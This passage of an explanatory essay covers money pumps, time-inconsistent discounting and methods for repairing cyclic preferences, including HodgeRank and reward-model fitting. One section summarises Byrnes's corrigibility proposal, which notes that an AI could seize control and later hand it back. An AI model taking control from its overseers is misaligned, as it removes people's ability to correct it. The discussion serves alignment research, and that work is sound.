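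The swaps have to take place on one day. If months passed between them, the loss might come from a change of mind instead of the cycle. The pump also needs four assumptions:

- The person prefers each new payment by some margin, so there is a fee small enough for them to accept.
- They care only about amounts and dates, so their earlier swaps don't affect which payment they want.
- The trader can offer all three payments.
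- The person judges each swap as if it were the last.

A person who knew about all the offers in advance would see that swapping for the 122 leads to 99 now, because they would go on to accept the final swap. They prefer 149 in twelve months to 99 now, so they would make the first swap and refuse the second, ending up with a payment they prefer to the original 100.

### A pump that survives foresight

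Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a series of offers that works even on someone who plans ahead like this. With the three payments, the trader makes these offers:

1. Swap the 100 for 99 now.
2. If the person refuses, swap the 100 for 123 in six months.
3. If they refuse again, swap the 100 for 150 in twelve months.

The trading ends as soon as the person accepts an offer, and if they refuse all three they keep the 100. They know all of this from the start. They would accept the third offer if they reached it, because 150 in twelve months is worth 105 to them. They would accept the second offer, because they prefer 123 in six months to the 150 in twelve months that they would get by refusing. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to 123 in six months, which is worth 98.4 to them, and they prefer 99 now. So they accept the first offer and lose 1, although they could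 have kept the 100 by refusing every offer.

More offers can make the loss larger. Suppose the trader first offers 92 now, then 114 in six months, then 142 in twelve months, and then makes the three offers above. The same reasoning leads the person to take the 92. Gustafsson describes a longer series in which someone pays more than a million dollars.

The pump in *Money Pump with Foresight* also works on people who plan ahead, but it relies on a persistent trader who repeats offers the person has refused. To predict the later rounds, the person has to trust themselves to choose rationally even after making a mistake, which they may then have no reason to do. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids this problem with offers that end the trading whenever the person makes the recommended choice. The person then has to trust themselves only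 at points they could reach without a mistake.

Gustafsson assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could keep for free. He also assumes that preferences are irrational if they would force a person to do this in even one possible situation, however unlikely. His argument is therefore about whether cyclic preferences are rational, and he does not estimate what they cost people in practice.

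Gustafsson also assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still ahead. Without that assumption, a person could decide at the start to refuse every offer, stick to that plan, and keep the 100. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection, that an agent could look at the whole set of offers before choosing. But when the third offer comes, the person following the plan would rather have the 150, so they would have to choose what they like less, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If they changed their preferences to fit the plan, they would escape the trader, but their preferences would no longer be cyclic. If they made it impossible to depart from the plan, they would be using an option that wasn't in the original problem and that may have a cost of its own.

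The dispute is about whether having made a good plan is a reason to follow it. Gustafsson thinks it isn't, because the reasons for making the plan no longer apply by the third offer. But someone who follows the plan ends up with 100 instead of the 99 they would get by reconsidering at every step, so it seems odd to call the plan-follower the irrational one.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed choosers

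A person can be time-inconsistent without having cyclic preferences on any day. Gustafsson's argument doesn't cover this case, because he holds preferences fixed throughout each series of offers. Shefrin (2025) gives two typical examples: people put something off until tomorrow and then put it off again, and they plan which risks to take but change their minds as events unfold.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers someone who divides a fixed stock over a period and values consumption less the further away it is. For example, suppose a person has 330 to spend over three months, and weights the months by 1, 1/2 and 1/3, as the hyperbolic formula does with k = 1. If their enjoyment each month is the logarithm of what they spend, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights: 180, 90 and 60. When the second month comes, the person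 has 150 left and the weights start again at 1 and 1/2. The best plan is now to spend 100 and 50, so they spend 10 more than they intended in the second month and have 10 less for the third.

Strotz calls people who don't foresee that they will change their minds spendthrifts, though economists now often call them naive. People who do foresee it can commit themselves by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz opens his paper with an example of commitment, Odysseus having his crew tie him up. They can also choose the best plan among those they will actually follow, and people who do this are called "sophisticated".

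In the spending example, sophistication doesn't help. The person knows they will spend two-thirds of what is left when the second month comes, but because their enjoyment is logarithmic, the best amount to spend in the first month is still 180. Locking away 60 for the third month would restore the original plan. By the first month's weights, this is worth about 1.45 of the 330, so the change of mind costs the person less than half a percent of the total.

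*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example in which the three types behave differently. On day 1, an agent weights rewards on days 1, 2 and 3 by 2, 1 and 2. On day 2, it weights rewards on days 2 and 3 by 3 and 1. The agent can stop on day 1 or continue. If it continues, it chooses on day 2 whether to take a quick reward or wait.

| Plan | Rewards on days 1, 2 and 3 | Value on day 1 | Value of what remains on day 2 |
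|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Continue, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

A naive agent continues because it intends to wait, but on day 2 it takes the quick reward and gets only 5 by its original standard. A sophisticated agent predicts this, so it stops and gets 8. An agent that can commit itself continues, waits and gets 9.

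A naive agent can also lose money to a trader. Take the person with k = 0.25 per day who prefers 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30, but prefers 100 at once to 110 a day later. Suppose they have a claim to 100 in 30 days. The later payment is worth about 0.81 more to them today, so they will pay the trader 0.50 to swap their claim for it. On day 30, the 110 due the next day is worth only 88 to them, so they will sell it to the trader for 90. They end up with 10.50 less than if they had kept the original claim.

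A sophisticated person avoids this pump because they won't pay for a swap that they expect to undo. But suppose they already have the claim to 110 and know that on day 30 the trader will offer them 90 for it. They would pay nearly 2 today to keep the trader away because they don't trust themselves to refuse the offer, even though refusing is free. Strotz sees nothing obviously irrational in a conflict between present and future selves, as long as the person takes it into account.

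An agent that keeps changing its mind can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can collect a reward only once, and the reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step it prefers to collect at the next step, so it never collects anything.

If this agent anticipated its own changes of mind, it could follow either of two stable rules: collect at any odd step, or collect at any even step. Each rule is stable because an agent that passes up its turn to collect expects to pass up the next step too, and it doesn't care about anything later. The first rule earns 1/2 and the second earns 2/3. Here the agent can choose the second rule by waiting at the first step, but Lattimore and Hutter see the general lack of a unique answer as another reason to avoid inconsistent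 discounting.

They also prove that small inconsistencies cause only small losses, so rounding errors in a discount factor do little harm. Measured by the agent's original weights, the loss is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at successive times, plus a remainder that can be made arbitrarily small by looking far enough ahead.

### Weights that stay put and weights that restart

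Strotz traces the inconsistency to discounting a date for how far away it is, rather than weighting the date itself. He might give champagne next September 26 more weight because it is his birthday, or less weight because it is a long way off. Only the distance changes as the day approaches, so only discounting for distance can make him change his plans.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, give an exact condition. They let an agent use a different set of weights at each moment. The agent never changes its plans, in any environment, exactly when its later weights are rescaled copies of its original ones:

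weight of date t, seen from date k = α(k) × original weight of date t

Here α(k) is a positive number that may depend on k but not on t. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change any comparison, so an agent that meets the condition keeps its plans. If the ratio between two weights changed, the agent would change its ranking of some pair of rewards on those dates.

Hyperbolic weights that stay fixed to calendar dates meet this condition. On day 30, the person who preferred 110 in 31 days to 100 in 30 days still gives day 30 a weight of 1/8.5 and day 31 a weight of 1/8.75. The 110 tomorrow is therefore worth 110 × 8.5/8.75 ≈ 107 today, which is more than 100, so they wait. They change their mind only if the weights restart with day 30 as day 0.

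The condition also explains why weights that restart at every moment are consistent only if they are exponential. Tomorrow, a date that is now two days away will be one day away, and a date that is now three days away will be two days away. For their relative weights to stay the same, we need

weight(3)/weight(2) = weight(2)/weight(1)

The same argument applies to longer delays, so each weight must be the same fraction of the one before. Strotz calls this the "harmony case".

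An agent can become more patient with age without changing its plans. Suppose step t, counted from the start of the agent's life, has weight 1/t². At step 1, the next step counts a quarter as much as the current one, and at step 10 it counts 83% as much. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) calls this kind of discounting effective for artificial agents because it combines consistency with a growing horizon.

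The drawback is that the agent must keep counting time from the same starting date. Two agents with the same formula can disagree about the same pair of payments just because they started counting at different times.

### Does going round a cycle lose anything?

*A confusion about preference orderings* raises a more basic objection to money pumps. If A, B and C are states that include everything the agent cares about, an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A is where it started, so it hasn't lost anything, however many rounds it completes.

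The agent loses something only if it also cares about money. But then the states must include its money, so a round may start at "A with 10 dollars" and end at the worse state "A with 7 dollars". An agent that can plan will foresee this and won't complete the round. An agent that can't plan will also fail at ordinary tasks, because it will never accept a worse state on the way to a better one. The author concludes that the money pump depends on the agent being unable to plan.

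This is a good reply to the first pump, with its three swaps. It is less convincing against Gustafsson's, because the person who takes the 99 plans ahead and correctly predicts every later choice. They could do better only by adopting a plan and sticking to it when they would rather not, so the objection depends on whether sticking to such a plan can be rational.

Some commenters on the post reply that preferences should apply to whole histories instead of momentary states. On this view, someone who happily pays for every round of a cycle has unusual tastes but no cyclic preferences. One commenter imagines a person who likes green shirts at weekends and red shirts on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and Monday. This person isn't exploited, because they get the shirt they want each day.

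But suppose the same person, for next Monday, prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They have a ticket for a red shirt on Monday. They swap it for a yellow ticket, swap that for a green one, and pay a dollar to get the red ticket back. They end up wearing the shirt they would have worn anyway, and they have a dollar less. The example requires only that the person doesn't care about the swaps themselves.

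The post's author answers that people never choose between complete histories, and that rationality places almost no limits on preferences over them. The commenter replies that people are indifferent to most details of a history, so we can group histories into a manageable number of outcomes.

The post also suggests that cycles may leave planning undefined. A planner needs something to aim for, but in a cycle every state is worse than some other state. An agent with a cycle could aim for one of Fishburn's unbeaten lotteries, but it can't find one from just a list of which option it prefers in each pair.

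### Which differences between outcomes count?

If outcomes can be histories, we can also remove a cycle by describing the outcomes in more detail. The person who faces Gustafsson's offers might prefer 123 in six months to "99 now, when I could have kept 100", even though they prefer 99 now to 123 in six months when they never had the option of keeping 100. They would then refuse the first offer. But with no limit on such distinctions, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, as niplav pointed out, so we learn nothing about an agent by calling it coherent.

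The philosopher John Broome proposed distinguishing between outcomes only when it is rational to care about the difference, and Gustafsson adopts a rule of this kind. Two outcomes count as the same if rationality requires a person to be indifferent between them, and as different otherwise.

Preferences that seem to form a cycle can turn out not to when the options are described more fully. For example, a person prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. The person thinks it is cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when the alternative is Rome. It is reasonable to care about being a coward, so staying at home instead of mountaineering and staying at home instead of visiting Rome count as different options, and the three preferences do not form a cycle.

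Asking before entering passes this test easily, since a host can have good reasons to care about the order. Gustafsson argues that "when I could have kept 100" fails it, because a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. One could object that people do feel regret, and that avoiding it is as reasonable as avoiding cowardice. Either way, we have to decide which concerns are reasonable before we can say whether preferences are coherent. Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory.

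Wentworth and Lorell use a much stricter limit in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Their agent moves through states for a fixed number of steps, each action has a certain result, and only the final state has any value. They prove that some policies can't be optimal unless all final states are equally valuable. For example, suppose the agent can reach every state from every other, but always stays where it is. For this policy to be optimal, state A must be at least as good as state B, because an agent that starts in A could have reached B, and B must be at least as good as A for the same reason. This holds for every pair of states, so they must all be equally valuable.

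The guard robot's patrol fails in the same way if the robot can move freely between the gate, the warehouse and the office. Its final position depends on where it started, so its behaviour can be optimal only if all three final positions are equally good. The patrol made sense when the robot was rewarded for moves along the way. Wentworth and Lorell note that any policy becomes optimal if we can choose the earlier rewards freely, since we can reward the agent for whatever it does.

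The theorem can therefore rule out some behaviour only because it assumes the agent doesn't care how it reaches the final state. Broome's limit lets the visitor care about asking first, but Wentworth and Lorell's restriction doesn't unless the final state records whether the visitor asked. They defend the restriction as a way to describe agents that act now to influence the distant future. One commenter objects that they assume values for outcomes at the start, although a coherence theorem is supposed to derive those values from preferences. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that their proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its current state.

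### Goals about what happens along the way

Steven Byrnes argues in *Consequentialism & corrigibility* that some useful goals can't be reduced to a ranking of final states. He begins with Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up eating, but if they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, they are buying cheap entertainment.

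Byrnes is mainly interested in AI systems that people can shut down or change. He suggests that such a system should rate each plan on how well it achieves the system's main goal and on how well it fits the idea that "the humans will remain in control". The second rating can't depend only on the final state, because humans would also be in control at the end if an AI took control now and gave it back much later.

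The state doesn't have to record the full history to represent this goal. If it records whether humans are in control, a designer can subtract a penalty for every step at which they aren't. This is an ordinary Markov reward, although Wentworth and Lorell's theorem excludes it because it isn't about the final state. A large enough gain on the main goal could outweigh the penalty for a period without human control, so the size of the penalty matters. Byrnes leaves open how to combine the two ratings.

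Byrnes concedes that an AI that cares only about the future will be better at bringing about the future it wants. He also leaves open how an AI would learn what "in control" means and how it would act in unfamiliar situations where the idea breaks down. One commenter points out that earlier research on shutdown had already considered utilities over histories. Another says the proposal is too abstract to judge until someone writes it down mathematically for a simple environment. Byrnes makes a good case that an agent can coherently have such a goal, but he doesn't show how to build an agent that reliably has it.

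### Why planning backwards can fail

Even coherent preferences about order can make planning harder. The usual method starts at the end. It finds the best last action in each state and records what that action is worth, then uses those values to choose the action before it, and so on back to the start. With three states, two actions and 20 steps, this means evaluating 120 combinations of state, action and step. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 actions, so comparing them all would take far longer.

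The method is fast because it records only one number for each state at each step. But when the visitor is in W with one trip left, the best choice and its value both depend on whether the visitor has asked, so one number isn't enough unless the state records the first trip.

Changes of mind cause a different problem, because the same reward can be worth different amounts on different days. In Lattimore and Hutter's three-day example, the agent chooses the quick reward on day 2, which is worth 9 by that day's weights but only 3 by day 1's. If the planner uses the 9 on day 1, it values continuing at 2 + 9 = 11 and continues instead of stopping for 8, even though continuing is worth only 2 + 3 = 5 by day 1's weights. To avoid this, the planner has to keep track of the rewards themselves, so that it can apply each day's weights to them.

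Weights fixed to dates don't have this problem. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives a backward formula for them. When the outcome of each action is certain, it becomes

V(t) = [γ(t) × r(t) + Γ(t + 1) × V(t + 1)] / Γ(t)

where γ(t) is the weight of date t, r(t) is the reward on that date, and Γ(t) is the sum of all the weights from t onwards. V(t) is then the weighted average of the rewards still to come. One number is again enough to summarise the future, as long as the planner knows the date as well as the state.

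## How can an inconsistent order be made consistent, and what is lost?

An agent with circular preferences may lose money to a trader, and it has no best option to plan for. One remedy is to replace its preferences with similar ones that are consistent. Sometimes another party has to do this, and *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* gives the example of an AI assistant for a gambler. The gambler's circular preferences predictably lose them money at the casino, although they otherwise care about money, so the assistant has to work out which preferences to act on.

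A repaired ranking can agree with as many of the original comparisons as possible, or it can stay close to the strengths of the preferences. For the three dated payments, these two aims lead to different rankings.

### Changing as few comparisons as possible

Suppose we know an agent's preferences between pairs of options, but not how strong they are. niplav suggests comparing the agent's preference graph with every possible strict ranking and choosing the ranking that takes the fewest edits to reach, where each edit adds or removes one edge. Reversing a preference takes two edits, one to remove the old edge and one to add the new one. Adding a missing preference takes one edit. Breaking an indifference also takes one, because the graph represents indifference as two edges in opposite directions and only one has to be removed.

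The person with the payment cycle prefers 100 now to 123 in six months, 123 in six months to 150 in twelve, and 150 in twelve months to 100 now. There are six possible rankings:

| Ranking, best first | Preferences it reverses | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 now, 123 in six months, 150 in twelve | 150 over 100 | 2 |
| 123 in six months, 150 in twelve, 100 now | 100 over 123 | 2 |
| 150 in twelve months, 100 now, 123 in six | 123 over 150 | 2 |
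| Any of the other three | Two of the three | 4 |

Three rankings tie, and each puts a different payment first, so the person still doesn't know which payment to take. If we knew how strong each preference was, we could break the tie by giving up the weakest. Here that is the preference for 100 now over 123 in six months, and giving it up would put the 123 first.

*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that a two-stage procedure gives the same results. The procedure removes the fewest edges needed to eliminate all cycles, then adds the missing edges in every way that produces a strict ranking. This works because all strict rankings of the same options have the same number of edges. Each extra edge removed therefore requires an extra edge to be added later, so removing the fewest edges also minimizes the total number of edits.

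Some cycles have only one best repair. Suppose an agent's preferences fit the order a, b, c, d in five of the six comparisons, but it prefers d to a. Reversing that one preference removes every cycle, and no other single reversal does. By contrast, niplav tried a graph with seven options and seven comparisons, five of which formed a cycle, and 49 of the 5,040 possible rankings tied for best.

### How common ties are

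*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* reports the number of tied repairs for every graph with up to five options, and for samples of larger graphs:

| Options | Graphs checked | Average number of tied repairs | Graphs with a single repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 (all) | 2.63 | 28.1% |
| 4 | 65,536 (all) | 4.91 | 16.4% |
| 5 | 33,554,432 (all) | 9.43 | 9.85% |
| 6 | 90,927 (sample) | 18.1 | 6.2% |
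| 7 | 1,580 (sample) | 36.4 | 3.6% |

The totals include graphs in which an option has an edge to itself, but including them doesn't change these averages. The average roughly doubles with each new option, and the essay conjectures that it grows without limit.

Cycles cause only some of these ties. Across all graphs of a given size, half of the pairs have no edge or edges in both directions, so the agent has no strict preference between those two options that a repair could keep. If we count only graphs with exactly one edge between each pair, there are eight graphs of three options. Six are already strict rankings, and the other two are cycles with three repairs each, so the average is 1.5 instead of 2.63.

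The essay also proves that finding the fewest edits is NP-hard. The proof uses Slater's problem, which is known to be NP-hard. It is the task of finding the strict ranking that requires the fewest reversals, starting with one edge between every pair of options. Each reversal counts as two edits, so a fast method for finding the fewest edits would also solve Slater's problem quickly. Checking every ranking is practical for five options, which have 120 rankings, but not for twenty, which have about 2.4 quintillion.

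### Fitting the closest potential function

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a faster method called HodgeRank. They designed it for ratings from online shops and similar sources, where the data are often incomplete and some items have many more ratings than others. It uses the strengths of the preferences and looks for the potential function φ, one number per option, whose differences come closest to the edge weights. "Closest" means that it minimises the sum of the squared errors:

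sum over all pairs of [weight from X to Y − (φ(Y) − φ(X))]²

This is a least-squares problem, solvable in polynomial time. If the agent has compared every pair and all comparisons count equally, an option's potential is the average amount by which the agent prefers it to each option, counting zero for the comparison with itself.

In the payment cycle, the 100 beats the 123 by 0.016, the 123 beats the 150 by 0.025, and the 150 beats the 100 by 0.049, so the potentials are:

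- 100 now: (0.016 − 0.049)/3 ≈ −0.011
- 123 in six months: (0.025 − 0.016)/3 ≈ 0.003
- 150 in twelve months: (0.049 − 0.025)/3 ≈ 0.008

HodgeRank puts 150 in twelve months first, 123 in six months second and 100 now last. This reverses two of the person's three preferences:

| Preference | Original strength | Fitted strength | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now over 123 in six months | 0.016 | −0.014 | 0.030 |
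| 123 in six months over 150 in twelve | 0.025 | −0.005 | 0.030 |
| 150 in twelve months over 100 now | 0.049 | 0.019 | 0.030 |

The original strengths have a loop sum of 0.090, but differences in potential must add up to zero, so the fit has to take a total of 0.090 off the three strengths. It takes 0.030, their average, off each one, which gives a squared error of about 0.0027, compared with about 0.0080 for taking it all off one preference. A preference in a cycle of three therefore keeps its direction only if it is stronger than the average of the three. Here, only the preference for the 150 over the 100 is.

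HodgeRank's ranking requires four edits, so it is one of the three worst by the other method. The results differ because HodgeRank will reverse two weak preferences to stay close to a strong one. If all three strengths were equal, HodgeRank would give all three payments the same potential.

The larger the remainder, the less the repaired ranking can be trusted. Jiang and colleagues use its size to judge whether the data have any reasonable overall ranking. In the payment cycle, the remainder accounts for 82% of the sum of the squared strengths, so the ranking captures little of what the person originally preferred.

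### What the repair does to the discount factors

Because the strengths are logarithms of ratios, we can turn the fitted values back into discount factors. The repair changes the factor for each half-year from 0.8 to about 0.824, and the factor for the full year from 0.7 to about 0.679. Since 0.824 × 0.824 ≈ 0.679, the person now discounts all three dates exponentially.

After the repair, the person values the 123 at about 101.4 today and the 150 at about 101.9. They would still give up the 100 for the trader's offer of 149 in twelve months. But they would refuse to exchange the 149, which they value at 101.2, for 122 in six months, which they value at 100.6, so the series of losing trades stops. To become consistent, they have given up two preferences that they may have been sure about.

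The result also depends on which options are in the graph. With only the 100 and the 123, there is no loop to repair, and the 100 stays ahead. Adding the 150 puts the 123 ahead of the 100, even if the person can't have the 150. The same can happen with the Borda count, a voting method in which an option gets a point for each option a voter ranks below it. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* describes HodgeRank's scores as a generalisation of that count.

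HodgeRank can also give some comparisons more weight than others, for instance because more people made them. Suppose we trust the person's judgment about the full year only a tenth as much as their judgments about half-years. The fit then takes about 0.075 off the year comparison and 0.007 off each of the others. This reverses the preference for the 150 over the 100, and the ranking becomes 100 now, then 123 in six months, then 150 in twelve. So before choosing a payment, we have to decide how much to trust each comparison, and we can't do that from the strengths alone.

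When some comparisons are missing, the remainder can have two parts. One consists of conflicts around triangles, as in the payment cycle. The other, which Jiang and colleagues call harmonic, consists of conflicts around longer loops that don't break down into triangles. For example, if four payments are compared in a ring but the two opposite pairs are not, any conflict is harmonic. Asking about those two pairs could tell us more.

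### Keeping the parts that were already consistent

A person might have consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products but not among foods in general. A good repair would leave the fruit and dairy rankings unchanged. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* tests whether repairs do this. It finds every group of options that the agent already ranks strictly and to which no other option can be added without breaking the strict ranking, then computes how often each group's ranking survives the repair. Over all graphs with five options, the average is 0.969 for the method that makes the fewest changes and 0.932 for HodgeRank with equal edge weights. In samples with seven options, the averages are 0.932 and 0.831.

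The measure favours HodgeRank because it counts a preference as surviving if the two options end up tied. In a three-way cycle with equal strengths, HodgeRank ties all three options, so it gets a perfect score without ranking any of them. Fewest changes scores two-thirds, because each preference survives in two of the three repairs. Fewest changes still has the higher average for five and seven options, so its advantage is probably larger than these averages show.

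Preserving every consistent part can require a very large number of rankings, whatever the method. The essay proves this with a stack of three-way cycles in which the agent prefers every option in a higher cycle to every option in a lower one. A consistent part can include only one preference from each cycle, so ten cycles have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 consistent parts. A single strict ranking can agree with two preferences in each cycle, so it preserves at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Preserving them all therefore takes at least 58 rankings, and with twenty cycles it takes more than 3,000.

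However, if the agent prefers everything in one group to everything outside it, the fewest-changes repair always keeps that group on top. The essay conjectures that HodgeRank also does this when all edges have equal weight. Computer checks of every graph with up to five options, and of random graphs with up to thirteen, found no exception. With unequal weights, HodgeRank can fail to do this, as an example from research on AI training shows.

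### What a single score discards

The reward models described earlier, which give each AI answer one score, involve a similar fit. The difference between two answers' scores predicts the log-odds of people's choice between them, which is the logarithm of the chance of preferring the first divided by the chance of preferring the second. The log-odds are edge weights in a comparison graph, and the scores are a potential function. The nodes are answers rather than dated payments, so any cycles this research finds are not evidence about preferences over time.

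Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that when all choices are close to even, the scores nearly match HodgeRank's potentials, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. The scores leave out the cyclic remainder. They can also misrank options when there is no cycle. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The log-odds are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2, which gives these potentials:

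- A: (0.4 + 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.27
- B: (2 − 0.4)/3 ≈ 0.53
- C: (−0.4 − 2)/3 = −0.8

B comes first, although a majority prefers A to each of the other answers. A method that makes the fewest possible changes would keep the majority's ranking, because that ranking is already consistent.

In Xing's example, A is the best answer, and the strengths are misleading because raters notice some differences more easily than others. Perhaps B is fluent and C is clumsy, while A's advantage is accuracy, which few raters check. A nearly even split can mean that two answers are about equally good or that the difference is hard to see. Choices alone can't distinguish these cases, but other measurements, such as response time, might help. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, they took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when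 the difference was largest.

The same problem could affect the payments. The strong preference for 150 in a year over 100 now has the most influence on HodgeRank's repair, but it would be the person's least careful judgment if it is strong only because they pay less attention to the length of the delay when it isn't divided.

Xing also measured the cyclic remainder in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. Xing dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. The cyclic remainder made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squared log-odds. Random variation in the votes would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The evidence was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The cycles may also result from pooling votes from many people with different questions. For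 this dataset, a single score discards a small amount of real information.

Whether a cycle is visible also depends on how much detail the nodes contain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into two parts: embedding loss, which comes from treating different answers as the same, and agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no score can fit. The paper's example is a cycle of three answers in which people prefer each answer to the next with probability 2/3.

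If the model's description makes the first and third answers look identical, they must get the same score, even though people prefer one of them. If the description distinguishes all three answers, each edge has a weight of ln 2, the loop sum is 3 × ln 2 ≈ 2.08, and no set of scores fits. In both cases the model does best by giving all three answers the same score. The total error is also the same, but it moves from embedding loss to agreement cost when the description distinguishes all three answers.

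Dong and colleagues tested the idea on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of dialogue. As the descriptions became more detailed, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The higher total beyond that level must partly reflect how the team fitted the scores or built the descriptions, not just conflict between preferences. If a more detailed description keeps all the information in a simpler one, a model can ignore the extra detail and do at least as well.

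Other researchers treat the remainder as noise to remove. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had language models compare sets of four answers and found cycles in 5–9% of the sets. They use a fast approximation to the fewest-changes repair:

1. Put any answer that has lost no comparisons at the front of the ranking, and any that has won none at the back.
2. If there is no such answer, choose the one with the most wins minus losses.
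3. Repeat with the answers that are left, then delete every comparison that contradicts the finished ranking.

The reward for each answer is its number of wins minus losses in the comparisons that remain. A model trained with these rewards scored 52.9 on the Arena-Hard test, compared with 48.4 for one trained on the unrepaired comparisons. But the next best method scored 52.0, and both scores had a margin of 1.1. The improvement suggests that many of the cycles were errors, but it doesn't show that all were, since the method's theory assumes that cycles come mainly from random error.

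### Is the remainder an error or a missing value?

A repair can remove something the agent cares about if the nodes leave out a relevant fact. For example, suppose the visitor who wants to ask before entering has one trip left. With the five-state rewards used earlier, asking is better than entering by 4.2 if they haven't asked yet, and entering is better than asking again by 0.8 if they have.

If the graph has only two nodes, "ask" and "enter", these preferences contradict each other. The fewest-changes method has to delete one of them but gives no basis for choosing which. If the two comparisons are averaged into one edge, HodgeRank gives asking an advantage of (4.2 − 0.8)/2 = 1.7. With the repaired preferences, the visitor would always ask and never enter. The repair discards the remainder, which contains the visitor's whole preference about order.

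The order needs no repair if it has four nodes instead of two: "ask, not having asked", "enter, not having asked", "ask again" and "enter after asking". One edge joins the first two nodes and another joins the last two, so the preferences no longer conflict.

We can look for such missing facts in data. If we separate the visitor's choices by whether they had already asked, the conflict disappears within each group. A conflict that came from random mistakes would probably remain in both groups, and it would tend to change when we repeated the questions. But people can make the same mistake every time, so repeating the questions isn't enough. We can also show the person the conflict and ask whether they want to withdraw one of the preferences or can name a difference we left out.

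The payment cycle is less clear. If we add the rejected payment to each node, as suggested earlier, the three preferences form three separate pairs of nodes and the cycle disappears. But the graph no longer ranks nodes in different pairs against each other. Of the 720 rankings of the six nodes, 90 agree with all three preferences, so the fewest-changes method now gives 90 tied repairs instead of three.

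Losing that information is acceptable if the person cares about what they refused. If they care only about amounts and dates, the extra detail hides a mistake. They would do better to decide whether 0.8 for each half-year or 0.7 for the full year reflects how they feel about waiting, then change the other to match.
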